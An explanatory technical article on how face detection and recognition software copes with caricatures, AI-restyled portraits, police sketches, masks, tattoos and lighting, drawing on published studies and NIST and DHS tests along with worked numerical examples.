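A caricature lies in the same direction from the average face as the real face, but farther away. This may be why people in psychological experiments have sometimes named caricatured line drawings faster than accurate ones. If a recognition model stored each face as its difference from the average, the exaggeration would not hurt the match either, because cosine similarity ignores length. But ArcFace computes its embedding from pixels, through layers trained on real human proportions, so doubling the length of a nose may not move the embedding farther in the same direction. Artists also exaggerate some features more than others, and two artists may choose different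 features of the same politician.

Early results were poor. In *Cross-modal Multi-task Learning for Graphic Recognition of Caricature Face*, Ming, Burie and Luqman (2020) trained one network to name people from photographs and another of the same design to name them from caricatures.

| Training pictures | Photographs named correctly | Caricatures named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98.1% | 53.6% |
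| Caricatures | 41.8% | 78.2% |

The network trained on photographs still got more than half of the caricatures right, so part of what it had learned carried over. But even the network trained on caricatures did much worse on them than the network trained on photographs did on photographs. Different artists' drawings of one person vary more than photographs of that person.

Matching caricatures to photographs was harder still. According to Ming and colleagues, the best of the original methods on WebCaricature, a collection of about 6,000 caricatures and 6,000 photographs of 252 people, accepted 57.2% of matching pairs while wrongly accepting 1% of non-matching pairs. Given a caricature, it ranked the right person first 55.4% of the time. A later network, CaVINet, classified 91.1% of caricature–photograph pairs correctly on a different collection. That figure counts correct rejections as well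 as correct matches, so it can't be compared with the 57.2%.

Ming and colleagues improved on the published results for both collections with a network that processes photographs and caricatures in the same early layers, then in separate later branches. All these methods learned from caricatures of well-known people, which exist in large numbers, but a private person usually has none.

### Anime portraits and makeup

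Recent research has moved from artists' caricatures to portraits that image generators make from photographs, partly because of online screening. Dai and colleagues mention that Meta compares the faces in suspected scam advertisements with public figures' profile pictures, and a scammer could try to evade such a check by restyling the celebrity's face.

Retraining the recognition model on altered portraits is the obvious remedy, but it changes the embeddings, so the operator may have to recompute every stored face. Dai and colleagues instead left ArcFace unchanged and inserted a small correction module halfway through it. At that point, the network has turned the picture into a 14 by 14 grid with 256 numbers at each position. The module adds a correction $\Delta H$ to this grid $H$, and the remaining layers compute the embedding from the sum:

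$$\hat z = F_{\text{back}}(H + \Delta H), \qquad \Delta H_j = s\,M_j R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the proposed correction at position $j$, scaled to a standard size, and $M_j$ sets how much of it to apply there. $s$ sets the overall strength for the whole picture. Both $M_j$ and $s$ lie between 0 and 1. The training target combined the embedding of one unaltered photograph (30%) with the average embedding of several photographs of the same person (70%). A penalty discouraged changes to pictures that ArcFace already handled well. Once trained, the module takes only the altered portrait as input.

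Dai and colleagues trained one module on makeup and another on anime portraits. They tested the modules on people whose pictures had not been used in training, using 1,800 makeup pictures of 100 people and 900 anime pictures of 50 people. The table gives Rank-1 accuracy and the TAR at a FAR of 0.01%.

| Pictures | Method | Rank-1 | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup | ArcFace | 87.0% | 56.8% |
| Makeup | ArcFace retrained on makeup | 88.8% | 47.3% |
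| Makeup | Best makeup-removal program, then ArcFace | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Makeup | ArcFace with correction module | 96.1% | 88.1% |
| Anime | ArcFace | 94.9% | 75.5% |
| Anime | ArcFace retrained on anime | 97.2% | 77.9% |
| Anime | ArcFace with correction module | 96.8% | 92.5% |

The module raised the average true accept rate (TAR) across makeup and anime from 66.1% to 90.3%. Retraining helped slightly with anime but made verification worse for makeup, even though it improved the ranking.

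The two tests don't establish that makeup disguises people better than anime does, because they used different people, thresholds and generators. In addition, InstantID, which made the anime portraits, starts from an embedding of the sitter's face. Its published code computes that embedding with AntelopeV2, the same version of ArcFace that Dai and colleagues tested. The portraits may therefore preserve exactly the features that this recognition model uses, whereas an artist drawing by hand doesn't work from such an embedding.

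The module helped much less with pictures from generators that were not used in its training. For a different makeup program, the TAR rose from 40.9% to 51.5%, and for anime portraits from three other generators it rose from 52.3% to 60.2%. Changing only the strength of the anime style did little harm (the TAR was 90.7% before correction and 97.2% after). The lower figures are the better guide for a screening system, because it would have to cope with whichever generator people use.

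The Rank-1 scores should be read with similar caution. The anime portraits came from 50 people, all of whom were on file, so the software never had to recognise that a person was missing. The correct match would rank first less often among a million candidates. When the detector found no face, the researchers' software used the centre of the picture, which suits a portrait but wouldn't help with a small figure in a comic panel. The FAR of 0.01% applies to pairs of ordinary photographs. The team kept the same threshold for altered portraits, for which the actual rate of false matches could be higher or lower.

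### How far software agrees with people

If a restyled portrait no longer resembles its sitter, a recognition model that rejects it is arguably right. Yun and colleagues therefore collected human judgements. They used three generators to restyle photographs in ten styles, such as watercolour and anime, at seven strengths. Seventy participants each looked at 91 pairs of a photograph and a restyled picture and decided whether both showed the same person. The researchers removed two participants for inconsistent answers, then kept only pairs that people had judged correctly, balanced between same-person and different-person pairs. This left 3,551 of 6,088 judgements. The collection can be used to test whether software succeeds where people did, but not to estimate how often people recognise stylised faces, because the filtering discarded their mistakes.

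At a false accept rate of 1%, ArcFace accepted 76.5% of the same-person pairs. On pictures from two other generators in new styles, it accepted 37.2%. With the threshold fixed at 0.4, ArcFace was right about exactly half of these pairs, the same score as a program that rejected every pair. Yet it gave a randomly chosen same-person pair a higher similarity than a randomly chosen different-person pair 87% of the time. Its embeddings still held information about identity, but that information was useless with a threshold chosen for photographs.

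In a separate experiment, 72 people chose which of two restyled pictures showed the person in a photograph. Their accuracy fell as the style grew stronger, steeply for one generator and gradually for the other two. It also varied between styles from the same generator, so no single strength setting marks the point where a likeness disappears. Yun and colleagues used these results to build a training set of about 224,000 pictures, using only settings at which people were right at least about 90% of the time. They rejected a limit of 70% because a participant can often rule out the wrong picture by the person's apparent sex alone.

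They trained a new recognition model, StyleID, on this set. They started from CLIP, the general model used in the tests on face-like objects, which on its own accepted only 25.6% of the same-person pairs. StyleID accepted 90.2%, and 74.4% with the new generators. On drawings by human artists in seven sketching styles, StyleID accepted 88.9% of same-person pairs, compared with 61.9% for ArcFace. AntelopeV2, another version of ArcFace, accepted 76.3%, so results for "ArcFace" depend considerably on the version. On ordinary photographs, StyleID was worse than ArcFace (95.3% against 99.7%).

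Dai and colleagues' results contradict some of this. Yun and colleagues found that, at a false accept rate of 0.01%, StyleID accepted 83.2% of true pairs and ArcFace 65.3%. On Dai and colleagues' anime portraits, StyleID accepted 37.5% and ArcFace 75.5%, although StyleID ranked the right person first slightly more often than ArcFace did.

The most likely explanation is that the teams set their thresholds differently. Dai and colleagues used pairs of photographs of different people. StyleID gives such pairs fairly high similarities, so its threshold had to be 0.554, more than twice ArcFace's, and most of the anime portraits scored below it. Yun's team used different-person pairs that each contained a restyled picture, and had filtered out any pair that a participant mistook for the same person. There were also fewer than 2,000 of these pairs, so a FAR of 0.01% allowed no false matches, and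 a single pair could have changed the result. Dai and colleagues' test is closer to what happens on a platform that applies the same threshold to photographs and portraits.

Larger training sets may help. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized-Face*, assembled 4.6 million stylised pictures of 62,000 people, mainly to detect unauthorised use of someone's likeness. They report that training on these pictures improved the TAR by 15.9% at a FAR of 0.01%, and by 13.3% at a FAR of 0.1% on pictures from unfamiliar generators. Yun and colleagues rebuilt the method and trained it on their own pictures, because Peng's weren't public. On the main set of restyled portraits, this version accepted 88.8% of true pairs, nearly as many as StyleID. With the two new generators it accepted only 50.3%, far fewer than StyleID, and on the artists' sketches it accepted 48.4%, fewer than plain ArcFace. A method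 that works well on one set of generated pictures may therefore do worse on pictures from other generators or on drawings made by hand.

### Police sketches

A police sketch is harder to match, because its maker usually has neither the suspect nor a photograph to look at. A forensic artist draws from a witness's description, or an officer assembles a composite from a program's stock of eyes, noses and chins. Errors of memory and description add to the differences caused by the change of style.

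In *Matching Forensic Sketches to Mug Shot Photos* (2011), Klare, Li and Jain searched 10,159 police photographs for the people in 159 sketches drawn from witnesses' descriptions. The right person was among the top 50 results for about a third of the 49 good sketches and about 8% of the 110 poor ones. The method predates ArcFace, but it did substantially better than a leading commercial system of the time. It also matched nearly all the sketches in a standard research collection drawn from photographs. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the witness's memory and description, and a better recognition model can't restore details missing from the sketch.

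Police have searched with sketches all the same. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a report by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology, found that at least half a dozen American police departments allowed sketch searches. One was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Amazon's Rekognition. Garvie cited a test of sketch searches in which the right person appeared among 200 candidates only about one time in 20. She also described a New York case in which detectives couldn't get a match from a blurred image of a beer thief. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson and arrested a man from the list of candidates.

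Garvie argued that such searches are likely to produce false leads and that police should stop making them. Some vendors, according to Garvie, advertised sketch searches as a feature. Police usually answer that a match is only a lead. New York's police commissioner, James O'Neill, wrote in 2019 that his department had never arrested anyone based on a match alone. The police argument has some merit, since a detective with no other evidence loses little by checking a list of names. But a search with no similarity threshold returns a full list of the closest candidates even when the culprit isn't on file. An officer who then compares those candidates with the sketch will find some resemblance, because the software selected them for it.

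In 2025 the police in Goodyear, Arizona, published lifelike portraits of suspects that their forensic artist had made from his sketches with ChatGPT. The police used them to appeal to the public, not to run face recognition searches. If an officer did search with one, the software would detect and align it easily, and its skin and shading would look like those in the training photographs. However, the generator has to invent every detail that the witness didn't mention, and ArcFace would use the invented details along with the remembered ones, so the portrait could closely match a stranger. Searching with both the sketch and the generated portrait in solved cases would show which finds the right person more often. The United States has no national register of the pictures that police submit to face recognition systems, so it is unclear how many departments still search with sketches or have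 begun to search with generated faces.

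## What happens when part of the face is covered

A face is occluded when an object, hair, a hand, a mask or paint covers part of it. A surgical mask covers the mouth and chin but leaves the eyes visible, whereas a change of drawing style alters the whole face. The visible part may be enough for a detector to find the face but not for a recognition model to identify the person.

### How a cover affects detection

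A Viola–Jones cascade discards a window as soon as it fails one stage, so a cover that upsets a few early features can cause a miss even if the rest of the face is in plain view. Whether it does so depends on the brightness of the cover as well as its size. In the earlier example of a photographed face, the eye band had a brightness of 60 and the cheek band 140. Suppose a plain mask of brightness $B$ fills the cheek band and takes up 40% of the window, and the uncovered part has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 45. The standard deviation of the whole window is then

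$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.6 \times 45^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 \times (B-100)^2}$$

| Cover | Cheek band | Cheek minus eye | Standard deviation | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 80 | 45 | 1.78 |
| Black mask | 30 | −30 | 49 | −0.61 |
| Pure red mask | 76 | 16 | 37 | 0.43 |
| White mask | 220 | 160 | 68 | 2.34 |

At the same threshold of 0.4, the white mask passes more easily than the bare face. The black mask fails because it is darker than the eyes, which reverses the difference in brightness. A deep shadow across the cheeks can do the same. The red mask barely passes, because the usual conversion to greyscale turns pure red into a dark grey.

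A white mask can still interfere with comparisons above it, such as the cascade's comparison of the eyes with the bridge of the nose. If the bridge has a brightness of 110, this difference is 50 with or without the mask, but the mask increases the standard deviation, which reduces the normalised value from 1.11 to 0.73. On a face with darker skin, the eyes might be at 40, the bridge at 65, and the uncovered part might have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. A white mask then reduces the value from about 1.0 to 0.31.

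Dark sunglasses make the eye band darker, which helps with the comparison between the eyes and cheeks. They also help with the comparison between the eyes and the bridge of the nose if they leave the bridge bare. Wraparound glasses hide the bridge, and a face with any kind of glasses may fail a later stage that depends on finer detail around the eyes. Viola and Jones observed informally in 2004, without giving figures, that their detector usually failed when something covered the eyes but usually still found a face with a covered mouth.

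A neural detector has no stages at which a single failure is final. It adds up evidence, so the visible features and the surrounding head and shoulders can make up for what is missing. The invented formula for a neural detector's score can be extended with a feature $h$ for the outline of a head and shoulders:

$$z = 6a + 2t + 2h - 6$$

When $h$ is 1, this gives the same result as before, so the bare photographed face still scores 0.95. Suppose a mask lowers the eyes-and-mouth feature $a$ from 0.9 to 0.6 and the skin feature $t$ from 0.8 to 0.4. The score drops to 0.60. If the picture is then cropped so tightly that $h$ is 0.2, the score drops to 0.23. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore find the masked person in a wide shot but not in the close-up.

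Real detectors can benefit from learning to use the area around a face, because many faces in the WIDER FACE dataset are too blurred to make out without it.

### Alignment and embedding

After detection, the software still has to place the corners of the mouth, even if a mask hides them. It estimates their position from the visible parts of the face and from the faces it was trained on. If it puts them too low, the alignment step shrinks the face to compensate, and the eyes end up too close together.

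Misplaced facial points can reduce recognition accuracy more than the loss of information from the covered area. In *Why Is Facial Occlusion a Challenging Problem?*, Ekenel and Stiefelhagen (2009) studied photographs of people wearing sunglasses or scarves. They found that missing information explained only a very small part of the drop in recognition caused by sunglasses. Misplaced facial points caused most of the drop, and recognition became very accurate once they corrected the alignment. Their recognition method compared small areas of the face separately and predates ArcFace, so the two causes may contribute differently in current software.

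The network computes an embedding from all the pixels, so even when a covered face is well aligned, its embedding mixes the person with the cover. Suppose, as a simplification, that each person's bare face has its own direction $f$, at right angles to everyone else's, and that masks add a shared direction $m$. If the embedding of a masked face is $0.8f + 0.6m$, the similarities are as follows.

| Pair of pictures | Same person | Two strangers |
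|---|---|---|
| Neither masked | 1.00 | 0 |
| One masked | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both masked | 1.00 | 0.36 |

When a person wears a mask in only one of two pictures, face recognition software scores the pictures as less similar. Masks in both pictures bring the score back up, but they also raise the score for pictures of different people, and a system with a threshold of 0.3 would match two strangers. Most of the software examined in the large mask tests described below showed this pattern.

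### Detectors tested on covered faces

When Yang and colleagues introduced WIDER FACE in 2015, they sorted faces by how much of their area was covered. The best of the four detectors they tested reached an average precision of 26.5% on faces with 1% to 30% covered, and 14.4% on faces with more than 30% covered. The two detectors that look for separate parts of the face did relatively well, which makes sense because they can still find the eyes when the mouth is hidden. RetinaFace later did far better on the collection, but its score also includes small and blurred faces, so it doesn't measure how well RetinaFace detects covered faces in particular.

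Ge and colleagues introduced the MAFA collection in *Detecting Masked Faces in the Wild with LLE-CNNs* (2017). It has 30,811 pictures from the internet with 35,806 faces, and every picture includes a covered face. Hands, hair and scarves count as masks, as well as medical masks. The detector they trained on these faces reached an average precision (AP) of 76.4%, at least 15.6 points higher than any of the six existing detectors they compared it with. Part of that lead must come from training on the same kind of pictures used in the test.

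### Tattoos and face paint

Tattoos and paint change the surface of the face but not its shape. For *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues collected 500 pairs of photographs from Google's image search and YouTube, each pair showing one person with and without a facial tattoo or paint. They ran dlib, MTCNN and a commercial detector on the pictures. The table gives the share of pictures in which each detector found no face.

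| Share of face tattooed or painted | dlib | MTCNN | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Less than a third | 1.3% | 0% | 0.6% |
| One to two thirds | 6.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| More than two thirds | 13.6% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

Small tattoos made little or no difference, but all three detectors failed more often as the coverage grew. The last row is based on 147 pictures, so MTCNN's 20.4% is 30 misses. The true number of misses is higher than the table shows, because detectors sometimes reported a region that wasn't the face, and these cases aren't counted as failures.

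The commercial product's average confidence score also fell, from 0.61 on unaltered faces to 0.31 on those with the largest coverage. MTCNN's fell only from 1.00 to 0.91, even though it missed many faces. Someone who looked only at the faces MTCNN reported would hardly notice how many it had missed.

Ibsen and colleagues then compared the altered photographs with the unaltered ones, using ArcFace and a commercial recognition system, at a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. Neither system rejected any true pair with a small tattoo or painting. With the largest tattoos and paintings, ArcFace rejected 13.2% of the true pairs it could compare, and the commercial system rejected 10.0%. If failures to process a picture also count as rejections, the figures rise to 30.9% and 19.8%. About two thirds of ArcFace's rejections are then processing failures, which a better recognition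 model couldn't have prevented.

The researchers inspected the undetected faces and found that many had tattoos or paint around the eyes or over most of the face. Some faces with marks in the same places were detected. This was not a controlled comparison, and heavily painted faces usually have paint around the eyes, so it is hard to separate the effect of where the marks are from the effect of how much of the face they cover. The photographs also differed in lighting and quality, but the researchers tried to limit these differences, which are unlikely to explain such a steady increase in failures with coverage.

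### NIST's tests of face masks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates recognition software from companies and universities, has run the largest tests of masked faces. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, published in July 2020, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka reported on 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. They used 6.2 million photographs of a million people, comparing pictures from applications for immigration benefits with webcam pictures from the US border, on which they had digitally drawn masks. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of unmasked photographs of different people.

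Without masks, the best algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of pairs of images of the same person. With the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face, they rejected about 5%. Some algorithms that rejected less than 1% of bare faces rejected between 20% and 50% of masked ones.

A second report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), followed in November. It added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March, for a total of 152. The next table shows how many times more often the median algorithm rejected true pairs with a mask than without one.

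| Upper edge of the mask | Submitted before the pandemic | Submitted after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Normal position over the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
| Near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

The newer software handled masks better, and some developers cut their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. The best results with masks were still only about as good as the best unmasked results from mid-2017. Ngan and colleagues also pointed out that when a traveller is rejected because of a bad pose or poor light, trying again usually works, but it may not help if the algorithm can't handle the mask.

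Most algorithms made slightly fewer false matches when only one picture had a mask. When both pictures had masks, false matches rose by a factor of 10 to 100 at the same threshold, while many algorithms rejected fewer true pairs than with one mask. The simplified example predicts this if masks add something shared to every embedding. Two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, had about the same false match rate in every combination, so the problem is avoidable.

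#### The colour of the mask

In the July test, most algorithms made more errors with black masks than with light-blue ones. In November, many made more errors with black and red masks than with light-blue and white ones. The table gives the share of same-person photo pairs that six of the earlier algorithms rejected when the mask was wide and worn in the normal position.

| Developer | No mask | Light-blue mask | Black mask |
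|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | 0.4% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Dahua | 0.4% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| Innovatrics | 0.6% | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0% | 34.5% | 48.9% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 64.7% | 74.0% |

The general result agrees with the worked example, in which dark covers do worse than bright ones, though Dahua and Innovatrics did better with black masks. But the example describes a cascade, and these figures are for complete recognition systems, most of which probably use neural networks. The figures also combine missed faces with failed comparisons. Mask colour did affect how often some algorithms failed to process a picture at all, but Ngan and colleagues say the reason for the colour differences is unknown.

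Camera exposure can't explain these differences, because the researchers added the masks after the photographs were taken. Exposure could matter a good deal with real masks, because a black mask may lead the camera to brighten the picture until the area around the eyes is overexposed, and a white mask may have the opposite effect.

#### Later results

The 2020 figures no longer describe the best software. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, which summarizes NIST's continuing test as of December 2023, covers 263 submitted algorithms. The best of them rejected 0.60% of true pairs with masks, more than four times the 0.13% rejected without masks. The company, whose own algorithm ranked third with masks, gives the false match rate as 0.0001%, or one in a million, which is ten times stricter than in 2020. If that rate is correct, the software has improved more than the drop from at least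 2.4% to 0.60% suggests.

NIST has since renamed its tests of recognition software the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Its overview page, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, was updated in March 2025 and still presents the November 2020 report as NIST's publication on masks.

### Tests with real masks

Digital masks fit well, have a single flat colour and never interfere with the camera. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested face recognition with real masks in 2020. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%*, 582 volunteers from 60 countries tried 60 combinations of camera system and recognition algorithm. Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* (2021) reports that the median combination identified 93% of people without masks and 77%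 with them, while the best identified 96% with them.

AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that even the better systems showed larger racial disparities when the volunteers wore masks. The systems tested had to take a usable photograph as well as match it. Sirotin, one of the testers, said a mask disrupts the local contrast around the face, especially a bright white mask on darker skin. The worked example shows one way this could happen in a cascade, though Sirotin was talking about cameras and picture quality rather than a particular detector.

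In the next round, 601 volunteers tried 50 combinations, which on average identified 95% of people without masks and 86% with them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. The gap between masked and unmasked faces was smaller than in 2020, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the 2020 figures are medians and these are averages. Neither round's percentages can be compared with NIST's, because DHS measured how often a system picked out the right person under time pressure, while NIST compared pairs of existing photographs.

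### Eyes, nose and mouth

The eyes appear to matter most for detection. The evidence includes the first two features of the cascade, the informal observation by Viola and Jones, and the failures that Ibsen and colleagues inspected. A test that hides equal areas around the eyes and the mouth in the same photographs would be stronger evidence.

In recognition tests, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the median error of the newer algorithms by 6, and a mask covering the nose multiplied it by 20. These algorithms therefore use a lot of information from the nose and the cheeks beside it. Even so, the best algorithms of 2023 matched more than 99% of masked faces, so the eyes, eyebrows and forehead must usually be enough to tell people apart.

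NIST didn't test covers over the eyes, so its results can't show whether the upper face is more useful than the lower. Ibsen and colleagues noticed low recognition scores for faces with marks near the eyes, but warned that a firm conclusion would need more control over where the marks are. Ekenel and Stiefelhagen's results suggest that covered eyes may hurt recognition mainly by disrupting face alignment. If so, covering the eyes could greatly impair a complete recognition system even if the mouth and jaw held enough information to identify someone.

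### Covered faces in drawings

Much less is known about drawn faces with hats, glasses, helmets or hair over the eyes. Marlys, with her glasses, is a single, ambiguous case, and the larger tests on cartoons, comics and paintings give no separate results for covered faces. It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled test, which would compare a detector's scores for the same drawn characters with and without each kind of cover.

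The line-drawing formula at least shows why the answer probably depends on how the artist draws the cover. The earlier example drawing, with 15% ink in the eye band and 10% in the whole window, had a value of 0.50. If the artist adds glasses with blank lenses, so that ink covers only 8% of the eye band and 8.6% of the window, the value drops to 0.29 and the drawing fails. If the lenses are solid black, ink might cover 60% of the eye band and 19% of the window, and the value rises to 1.53. A black hat or helmet adds ink away from the eyes, which lowers the value just as filling in the hair did.

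Covering the eyes may hinder neural detectors more in a simple cartoon than in a photograph. A photographed face still has skin, shading and a nose when the eyes are hidden, but a cartoon may have only a mouth and an outline left. But many manga artists draw the eyes as if they were visible through the hair, so a fringe in a drawing may hide less than a real one.

### Training on covered faces

The usual remedy is to train the software on covered faces. Developers can collect and label real examples, or add masks, hands and plain rectangles to ordinary photographs. The second method takes less work because the existing labels still apply, but the software may then handle artificial covers better than real ones. Tattoos are harder to add than masks because they have to follow the contours of the face and avoid the eyes, nostrils and mouth.

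The main drawback of training a detector to find covered faces is that it produces more false positives. If it no longer needs a mouth to detect a face, it may mistake an object with two dark spots for one. Wang, Yuan and Yu (2017) raised this problem in *Face Attention Network*. They trained a detector to give more weight to features inside the labelled face region, and they randomly cropped the training pictures so that it learned from incomplete faces. They reported an AP of 88.3% on MAFA, compared with 76.4% for Ge and colleagues' detector.

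Recognition software can improve quickly once developers expect masks. Slides from NIST (2020) show an error rate of 43% for an algorithm submitted before March 2020 and 5% for one submitted that July. NIST doesn't know how developers trained their software, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training on pictures of masked faces.

Ngan and colleagues outline a design that treats masked faces separately:

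1. Check whether the face has a mask.
2. If it doesn't, compute one embedding from the whole face and another from the area around the eyes. If it does, compute only the one for the eye area.
3. Compare whole faces when neither picture has a mask, and eye areas otherwise.

This keeps the mask out of the comparison, so it should prevent masks from making strangers look alike. But the system has to store two embeddings for each person and reprocess everyone already on file. It also discards any useful information outside the eye area whenever one picture has a mask, and an error in the first step leads to the wrong comparison.

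Another possibility is to train a generator to remove the cover before recognition. Ibsen and colleagues suggest this for tattoos and paint, along with retraining on altered faces, but they tested neither. Paint leaves the features underneath partly visible, so the generator has something to work from. For a masked face, it would have to invent the mouth and chin, which carries the same risk of a false match as a portrait generated from a police sketch. For a permanent tattoo, a simpler solution is to replace the photograph on file. Ibsen and colleagues mention a law that would require people to renew their identity documents after getting a facial tattoo.

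## How shadow and lighting change the result

A shadow does not cover the face, but it can darken a cheek as much as a tattoo or a black mask does. Software receives only the brightness of each pixel, which often has more than one possible cause.

### Pigment or shadow

The brightness of a point in a picture depends on how much light reaches the surface and what share of it the surface reflects. For a matte surface lit by one distant lamp,

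$$I = \rho\, s \cos\theta$$

where $\rho$ is the reflectance, $s$ the strength of the lamp, and $\theta$ the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp. The far side of a nose gets no direct light because it faces away from the lamp. If the nose also blocks the light on its way to the cheek, it leaves a cast shadow there.

An image patch with a brightness of 60 could show skin that reflects 60% of a light of strength 100, or darker skin that reflects 30% of a light of strength 200. *TrueSkin* (2025) describes a photograph in which this ambiguity misled every method tested. Most of the person's skin is backlit and looks darker than it is. In another photograph, strong reflections make tan skin look light.

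*In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, proves that no useful calculation gives the same answer for a face under every light. The paper shows that, for any two pictures and almost any two distant lamps, some smooth matte object would produce one picture under one lamp and the other picture under the other lamp.

A calculation unaffected by lighting can't distinguish two people, or even a face from a cushion. For any two pictures, such as a photograph of Anna and a photograph of Beth, some object would look exactly like the first when lit by one lamp and exactly like the second when lit by another. The calculation must give that object the same value under both lamps, so it gives both pictures the same value.

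The object is easiest to construct if one lamp shines from the direction of the camera and an equally strong one shines from directly to the left. Let $J$ be the brightness of a point in the picture lit from the front and $I$ its brightness in the picture lit from the left. Both contain the same reflectance, which cancels when one is divided by the other, and what remains is the slope of the surface from left to right:

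$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{I}{J}$$

Where $I$ is 120 and $J$ is 60, the surface rises two units for every unit to the right. Adding up the slopes along each row gives the shape, and dividing either picture by the light this shape would receive gives the pigment at each point.

The result would be a steep painted ramp, not a head. The proof therefore rules out a calculation that works for all objects, but software designed for faces can still be right most of the time by relying on what heads usually look like.

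Chen and colleagues also found that lighting only weakly affects the direction in which brightness changes fastest at each point. They tested this on 450 photographs of ten people, with each person lit from 45 directions. With one photograph of each person on file, comparing the directions of brightness change gave no errors when the lamp was up to 50 degrees from the camera and 1.4% errors between 50 and 77 degrees. Comparing brightness alone gave no errors up to 25 degrees, 11.7% between 25 and 50, and 65% beyond 50. Recognizing ten people in a fixed pose is an easy test, but the result helps explain why HOG, which also uses edge directions, became popular.

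### Even dimming and shadow edges

A cascade responds differently to dim light and to a cast shadow, as the eye-and-cheek example shows. The table is for a window where, as in the mask example, the cheek band fills 40% of the area and the rest has a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 45. Each shadow multiplies the brightness by 0.4.

| Lighting | Eye band | Cheek band | Difference | Standard deviation | Normalised difference |
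|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full light | 60 | 140 | 80 | 45 | 1.78 |
| Half the light everywhere | 30 | 70 | 40 | 22.5 | 1.78 |
| Shadow on one side of the face | 42 | 98 | 56 | 49 | 1.15 |
| Shadow across the cheeks | 60 | 56 | −4 | 42 | −0.10 |

The normalisation cancels uniform dimming, so halving the light leaves the result at 1.78. A shadow across the cheeks reverses the sign of the difference, as the black mask did, and no normalisation can correct that. A shadow down one side affects this feature less because it darkens half of each band, though it would distort any feature that compares left with right.

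Like sunglasses, the shadow of a hat brim helps with the comparison between eyes and cheeks, but it also darkens the bridge of the nose. If the bridge drops from 110 to 44 and the eyes from 60 to 24, the difference shrinks from 50 to 20. Even if the standard deviation stays at 45, the normalised value falls from 1.11 to 0.44.

Dimming or brightening a face evenly is harmless only while the camera can still record the differences in brightness between its parts. Suppose the eyes have a brightness of 60 and the cheeks 140. At a hundredth of the light, these values would fall to 0.6 and 1.4, which both round to 1. At five times the light, both would be recorded as 255, the maximum. Darkness also makes pictures noisy because light arrives in separate photons. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%.

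### Neural detectors at night

Neural detectors learn to handle different lighting mainly from their training pictures. *B-FPGM* (2025), a paper on small face detectors, notes that the pictures in the WIDER FACE collection vary in lighting, pose and resolution. Training rewards the network for giving a high score to faces in sun, shade and indoor light, so it can learn several patterns of light and dark that count as a face. It gets less training on lighting that is rare in the collection.

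The usual test for low light is DARK FACE, a set of 6,000 labelled photographs taken at night on streets and bridges and in parks, according to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025). *Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation* (2023) compares detectors on it.

| Detector | Training | AP on DARK FACE |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | WIDER FACE | 8.6% |
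| DSFD | WIDER FACE | 16.1% |
| DAI-Net | WIDER FACE, with artificially darkened copies | 28.0% |
| DSFD | WIDER FACE, then DARK FACE | 46.0% |
| DAI-Net | WIDER FACE, then DARK FACE | 52.9% |

RetinaFace had reached 91.4% on the hardest part of WIDER FACE. Darkness may not explain the whole drop, because the two collections also differ in their scenes and face sizes. But the large gain from training on night photographs shows that a big part of the problem is the lack of such pictures in the original training data.

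DAI-Net, the paper's own method, builds on the idea that brightness is reflectance times light. It adds a branch to the early layers of DSFD. During training, the network receives each photograph along with an artificially darkened copy, and the branch is trained to output the reflectance, which should be the same for both. The finished detector doesn't need the branch, but its early layers keep the weights they gained from training with it. In a simpler version of the test, adding this branch raised the AP from 15.2% to 20.5%, while a branch trained to output the light instead raised it only to 16.5%.

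Training DSFD directly on the darkened photographs, without the branch, lowered its AP from 15.2% to 11.6%, so artificial darkness evidently differs from the real kind. *AegisBench* (2026) found that training on artificially darkened pictures helped detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures. The test pictures had the same kind of artificial darkness, though, so this doesn't predict how the detectors would do on a real night. Before the extra training, they found nobody at the darkest of three artificial settings, and a lower threshold wouldn't have helped, because their AP was below 0.2%. After further training on the two milder settings, they found 6% to 19% of the people at the darkest one.

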